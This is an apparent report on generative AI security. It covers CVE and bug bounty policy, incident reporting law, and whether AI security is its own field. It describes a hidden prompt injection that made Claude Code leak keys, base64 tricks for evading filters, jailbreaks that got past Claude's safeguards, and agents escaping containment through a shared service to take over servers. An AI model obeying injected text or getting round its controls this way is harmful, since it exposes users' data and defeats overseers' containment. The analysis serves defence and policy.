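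Flaws in a hosted model are less likely to get a CVE number. OpenAI's November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, OpenAI also generally does not assign numbers to problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. Other companies do this differently. For example, EchoLeak has a CVE number even though Microsoft fixed it entirely on its own servers.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA considers a CVE useful only if a particular model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and if the CVE would help users find and fix the problem. It says extraction, membership inference and adversarial inputs affect every model, so assigning CVEs to them would only repeat that models are vulnerable. It compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies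 in the application and not in the database. NVIDIA makes one possible exception for a deliberately backdoored model, because the poisoned file can be identified and replaced.

The comparison with SQL injection is weak, because a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query. Attack success rates also vary widely between models, as the competitions on agents showed, and a customer would want to know if a supplier's latest version was much worse than the last. But a CVE record is a poor way to report such a rate. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that machine-learning flaws have to meet a statistical threshold, whereas a conventional flaw is either present in a version or not.

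The CVE Program has taken a position close to NVIDIA's. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its view that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the program formed a working group on AI in August 2024 and published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025. The group later drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products.

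AI is finding so many flaws in ordinary software that the people who process them are struggling to keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast by the engineer Jerry Gamblin of about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, 46% more than in 2025. Participants at a forum in July complained of duplicates, false alarms and overworked volunteers, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). Gamblin warned against panic, because only a small share of published flaws need urgent action. AI could also speed up repair. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes. Yet only 18% of the organisations in IBM's study used agents to find and manage vulnerabilities.

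### What bug bounties accept

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. The table gives counts of how those policies treat different kinds of report.

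| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are small, but companies clearly prefer reports that resemble conventional security flaws or protect their own property. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason not to treat a jailbreak as a break-in, but it doesn't justify ignoring it, since the harm usually falls on people outside the session. Google also said that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI said it could not fix some problems directly.

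An exclusion from the main scheme doesn't always mean that a company ignores the problem. OpenAI and several others accept such reports through separate channels. Policies are also changing quickly. Piao and colleagues counted seven companies that updated their rules on AI in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. (Their earlier dates need some caution. They have Asana accepting reports of prompt injection in June 2020, two years before Willison named it.)

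### Who has to be told, and how soon

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. Help Net Security lists four that may apply to companies using or developing AI.

| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| DORA, for EU financial companies | 4 hours for a major incident |
| NIS2, for essential services in the EU | 24 hours for an early warning |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours for an incident involving a frontier model |
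| SB 53, California | 15 days |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. A short reporting deadline is little help if nobody notices the incident. For example, Anthropic discovered only in July 2026 that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems in April. These deadlines also apply to reports to authorities, so a company that builds on someone else's model may still depend on its supplier to tell it about a flaw.

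Even a well-informed customer may struggle to keep up with new versions of some agent projects. OWASP found that seven of the 53 it tracks release updates daily or faster, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours. A security team cannot review every version before installing it at that speed. It may install something like the malicious LiteLLM packages if it skips the review, but waiting leaves it without the latest fixes.

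### Standards and law

Official guidance appeared fairly soon after ChatGPT, but binding duties are taking longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | NIST publishes the edition of its attack catalogue that covers generative AI |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| March 2025 | NIST publishes a revised edition |
| April 2025 | ETSI, a European standards body, publishes baseline security requirements for AI (TS 104 223) |
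| August 2025 | EU duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | An EU amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

NIST's catalogue and ETSI's requirements are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The AI Act is binding, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against attack and report serious incidents. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which are the attacks researchers studied on predictive models. It does not list prompt injection, although a regulator could treat it as an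 input designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and took effect six days before they would have begun. Emerging Europe argues that companies should not treat the delay as a reprieve, because those that cannot list their AI systems in 2026 will struggle to document compliance in 2027. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 have lost little, but the delay gives the others less reason to hurry.

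### Worse than the web or the cloud?

Security also lagged behind the web. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting an error in one line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws. This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of rules that many other companies later adopted in some form. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, write that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and that the number for Microsoft's database software fell by 91% in a similar comparison.

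Security warnings came sooner for generative AI than for the web. OWASP published its first list of web application risks in 2003, about ten years after the first popular web browser, but it published its first list for language models eight months after ChatGPT's release. Early warnings do not guarantee early protection, however. According to the NCSC, SQL injection peaked around 2010, years after OWASP began warning web developers about it.

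The cloud is harder to use as a comparison because companies are still learning to secure it. Badly configured cloud services were one of the two most common causes of AI breaches in IBM's study, so part of the apparent lag in AI security is an older lag in cloud security.

The surveys show that many companies lack basic controls, but not that they are further behind than companies adopting earlier technologies were. A fair comparison would require asking similar companies the same questions at the same stage of adopting each technology, and these surveys can't provide that. IBM's report, now in its 21st edition, began too late to cover the early web, and it studies a different set of companies each year.

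A security lag as long as the early internet's could do more damage now. The internet didn't reach a billion users until about 2005, so its early security failures affected far fewer people than a flaw in ChatGPT could today.

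## Is generative AI security a separate field?

Researchers disagree about whether generative AI security is a field of its own or part of an older one. Companies face a similar question when they decide who should secure their generative AI. Software security staff, the engineers who adapt the company's models and the people responsible for AI safety could all claim the work, and each group would start with different tools.

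A separate field would need its own object of study, threat models, methods and institutions. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, puts institutions first, arguing that a discipline should be understood mainly through how it is organised. By that standard, generative AI security isn't yet separate. Its researchers publish largely at conferences on machine learning or computer security, and Debar and colleagues mention whole conferences, such as IEEE SaTML, on attacks against machine-learning models in general. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, dates from 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team began with ordinary software flaws and attacks on classifiers, and took on generative products later.

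Generative AI security does better on the other criteria. It has a clear object of study in models that produce open-ended content, and some of its threat models are new, such as indirect prompt injection. Its methods are less settled. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and research and found it unclear what AI red teaming means or how it relates to the cybersecurity practice of the same name. They think red teaming may be valuable, but they say that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

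### A distinct problem

Zhu and colleagues argue that generative AI security is a distinct field, although they acknowledge that many of its challenges are familiar from machine learning and computer security. Their best argument is that generative models are general. An object detector does one job, so its developer can list the ways it might fail. A language model can hold a conversation, write a technical report or produce code, and an attacker can talk it into misbehaving, much as a fraudster manipulates a company's staff. Zhu and colleagues note that society has had thousands of years to learn how to deal with scammers, but only a few to learn how to protect generative AI.

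The defences they propose follow from this. One is an "AI firewall", a second model that checks all of the first model's inputs and outputs. It could also check a user's messages as a series, since a request that seems harmless alone may look suspicious after earlier ones.

New defences don't necessarily make generative AI security a new field. An AI firewall, like a spam filter, is a model that reads messages and blocks the bad ones, and attackers have adapted to AI firewalls much as spammers adapted to filters.

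### An old field with harder problems

Rando and colleagues see generative AI security as a continuation of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, with the same unsolved problems in a worse form. One example is unlearning, or making a model forget something. At first, researchers wanted a model to behave as if it had never seen a particular training record. This goal can be defined exactly and met exactly, most simply by retraining the model without the record.

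Researchers often want to remove a whole subject from a language model, such as how to make biological weapons. The relevant knowledge is spread over many documents and overlaps with ordinary biology, which the model should keep, so nobody can specify exactly what it should forget. Success is also hard to check, because a model that no longer produces a fact may still hold it in its parameters.

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties, from defining success to reproducing results, and identify which ones affect each of six research topics. All seven affect data poisoning, while three affect membership inference.

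NIST also covers predictive and generative models in one catalogue of attacks. The OECD (2026), which summarises that catalogue, says predictive AI still dominates industrial applications, so a field that covered only generative models would ignore much of what industry uses.

The argument that generative AI security is a continuation of earlier machine-learning security is weakest for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly, for example by checking whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. The most promising defences, such as CaMeL, also rely more on ideas from conventional security than on better-trained models.

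### Systems security with an unreliable part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and other organisations, argues that developers should treat a model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. They should assume it might request anything, and have separate software check each request against a written policy before carrying it out. This software, called a reference monitor, blocks a forbidden action whether it results from an attacker's text, a mistake or the model's own objectives.

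The paper supports this with eleven attacks on real products. In all eleven, the product failed to control where information could go, and in at least six the agent had more permission than it needed. In one case, text hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and leak them through a network command. The product required approval for many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly allowed this one without asking. Security engineers would recognise this error from software that contains no model. Because the researchers chose the cases, the counts don't show how common each failure is.

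Microsoft's experience partly supports the systems view. By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products. In one video-processing application, an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a malicious file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network, as they would have done in any other program. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack that reconstructed encrypted chatbot answers from the lengths of their tokens. It exploited how the service transmitted text rather than a weakness in the model. But they conclude that language models both amplify old risks and introduce new ones.

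Writing the policy is the hardest part of the systems approach. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent gets its task in a sentence, and the task may change as the work proceeds. Someone has to turn "do not share sensitive data" into a rule that software can enforce. If another language model does this, the trusted part of the system again depends on an unreliable component.

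*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes the deeper difficulty of identifying what assumption security proofs for agents could rest on. Proofs in cryptography rest on a stated assumption, such as that factoring certain large numbers is too hard for an attacker. The paper concludes that traditional principles can stop many attacks, but that some kinds of attack pose new problems. Researchers who start from conventional security therefore accept part of Zhu and colleagues' case.

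The systems approach also does little when the harm is in the text itself. If a chatbot writes a phishing email for a permitted user, there may be no forbidden action for a reference monitor to block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its argument to agents' actions and does not cover how to prevent false or deceptive output.

### Safety and security

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it and security as protecting the system from malicious people, and argues that managing AI risk requires both. As a safety measure, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals won't stop a determined user unless they also withstand attack.

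Safety and security researchers also treat probability differently. If a model fails dangerously in one of every million ordinary conversations, its developer might decide that the risk is acceptable. But an attacker who learns what triggers the failure can cause it every time. Safety researchers therefore tend to reduce the average loss, while security researchers try to reduce the largest loss an attacker could cause.

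This difference helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Early critics said that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security perspective, refusal is a critical property of the system, and its failure matters even if the answer is useless. Studying such failures early would prepare developers for models that know more. Their argument looks stronger since the GTG-1002 campaign, in which attackers got past Claude's safeguards and broke into real organisations.

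Safety and security can also conflict. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to attack but often less accurate for ordinary users. A watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-made, helps identify text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, but a determined attacker can remove it. Watermarks are therefore still worth using, though they can't be relied on to catch fraud.

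Qi and colleagues don't want to merge the two subjects, because people may then forget one of them. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In the technical report for Llama 2, a Meta language model, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security". This is a crude measure, but it suggests where the developers' attention was. (Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas, which could cause misunderstandings in international negotiations.)

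There are also practical reasons to keep generative AI security somewhat separate from traditional security. Microsoft's red team tests for harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot's replies to someone in distress, or the genders an image generator gives to a boss and a secretary. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such harms are subjective and hard to measure, whereas traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rate for severity. Skill at finding security flaws doesn't qualify someone to judge these harms.

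### The four differences since 2024

Zhu and colleagues list four differences between generative AI and earlier machine learning. Later evidence supports their claim about emergent abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that larger models can often understand text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols. An attacker can use such an encoding to hide instructions from a filter, but a smaller model might not understand them. The agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 also cooperated in ways that the company had not anticipated when it designed its precautions.

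The evidence also supports the claim that generative AI has a larger attack surface, but only part of that difference is a new kind of risk. Spam filters already learned from attackers' messages, so poisoning through public data is an old risk on a much larger scale. Indirect prompt injection is a bigger change, because an email can't give a spam filter a new task.

Zhu and colleagues correctly expected companies to integrate models deeply with other systems, but their description of this access as "unmediated" is now less accurate. Claude Code, for instance, has permission rules, a model that assesses actions, and an optional sandbox. Attackers now look for gaps in such controls, so the problem looks more like conventional systems security than it did in 2024.

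### Cheap models and valuable work

The argument about economic value has weakened the most over time. Zhu and colleagues expected the high price of inference (running a trained model) to limit early systems mostly to valuable work, which would attract more attackers.

Prices for a given level of performance then fell steeply, yet companies used models for more valuable work. McKinsey found that more large companies were scaling agents than a year earlier, and Anthropic says Claude writes most of the code the company merges. A company automates a task if the model costs less than the task is worth.

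| Task | Worth to the company | Calls to the model | Cost at $1 a call | Cost at $0.01 a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a contract | $50 | 5 | $5 | $0.05 |
| Sort one email | $0.05 | 1 | $1 | $0.01 |
| Fix a software bug with an agent | $100 | 200 | $200 | $2 |

Only the contract review is worthwhile at the higher price, but all three tasks are at the lower one. Cheaper inference adds a task worth five cents and also the most valuable task, which was too expensive before because an agent calls the model many times.

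The conclusion therefore holds only in part. Generative AI now does a lot of valuable work, so there are many attractive targets, but it is now cheap enough for less valuable work too. The value of a task is also a poor guide to the value of an attack. Sorting an email is worth five cents to the company, but the agent that does it can read the whole mailbox. EchoLeak likewise exploited an assistant that answered everyday questions. Attackers want the access a system has, so the economic argument largely reduces to the argument about integration.

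Zhu and colleagues describe a defence that runs a model ten times on the same prompt and uses a second model to pick the answer that best follows the developer's rules. They considered it effective but too expensive, since it multiplies the cost by about ten. Falling prices have made that less of an obstacle, although they also let attackers afford more attempts.

### Ownership, vulnerabilities and funding

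Microsoft's red team works with its Office of Responsible AI to define harmful content. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This division of work suits a flaw like the outdated video component, which a product team can replace. It works less well for a jailbreak of another supplier's model, because the product team can add filters but cannot retrain the model.

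The choice of field also affects what counts as a vulnerability. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt injection that makes an agent request a forbidden payment, and the reference monitor blocks the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would not count this as a security violation, because the payment was never made. If the researcher instead reported a way to bypass a model's trained refusals, Qi and colleagues' argument would make that a security failure even if the model's answer was harmless. Two companies could therefore treat the same report differently and both be consistent.

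Legal responsibility may depend on similar distinctions. Qi and colleagues explained that a US company could be liable if it installed no safeguards and its model caused harm. But if it followed best practice and a user deliberately got past the safeguards, the user's actions might break the legal link between the company and the harm. They noted in 2024 that this area of law was unsettled and that there was no agreed best practice against such attacks.

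Funding bodies have also separated safety from security. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for defences against attacks on AI. A project to make a model's refusals more resistant to jailbreaks would have had a safety aim and a security method, so it might not have fitted neatly into either programme. These examples date from 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about current budgets.

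Teaching would differ as well. A course based on adversarial machine learning would focus on finding attacks and testing defences, and one based on systems security on permissions, isolation and information flow. Neither would prepare a student to assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress. For that, Microsoft's red team consults experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

### One incident, four diagnoses

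The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the four positions can differ. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the incident directly. The other rows of the table show how each position's reasoning would apply to it.

| Position | Main diagnosis | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct field | Agents combined their abilities in ways nobody had foreseen | Monitor groups of agents for unexpected behaviour |
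| Adversarial machine learning | Hard to classify, because no outside attacker supplied a malicious input | Define a narrow test for the behaviour before claiming to have fixed it |
| Systems security | OpenAI restricted direct internet access but left an indirect route through a shared service | Check every route, including shared services |
| Safety and security together | The agents pursued their task by harmful means, and the controls failed to contain them | Change the training and repair the controls |

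Some critics conclude from such incidents that no system can contain a sufficiently capable model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI had applied sound principles incompletely, so its failure doesn't show that containment is impossible. This explanation is reasonable, but it could be given after any escape. It would be more convincing if developers could show before a test that they had covered every escape route, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

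In 2024, Qi and colleagues listed loss of control over autonomous systems as a safety problem and called such risks "inherently speculative and futuristic". Two years later, agents took over servers that nobody had told them to attack. If a company gave such an incident only to its network engineers, they might close the route the agents used and put the same model back to work. The people who train the model, working alone, might reduce the behaviour but leave the route open for the next model.
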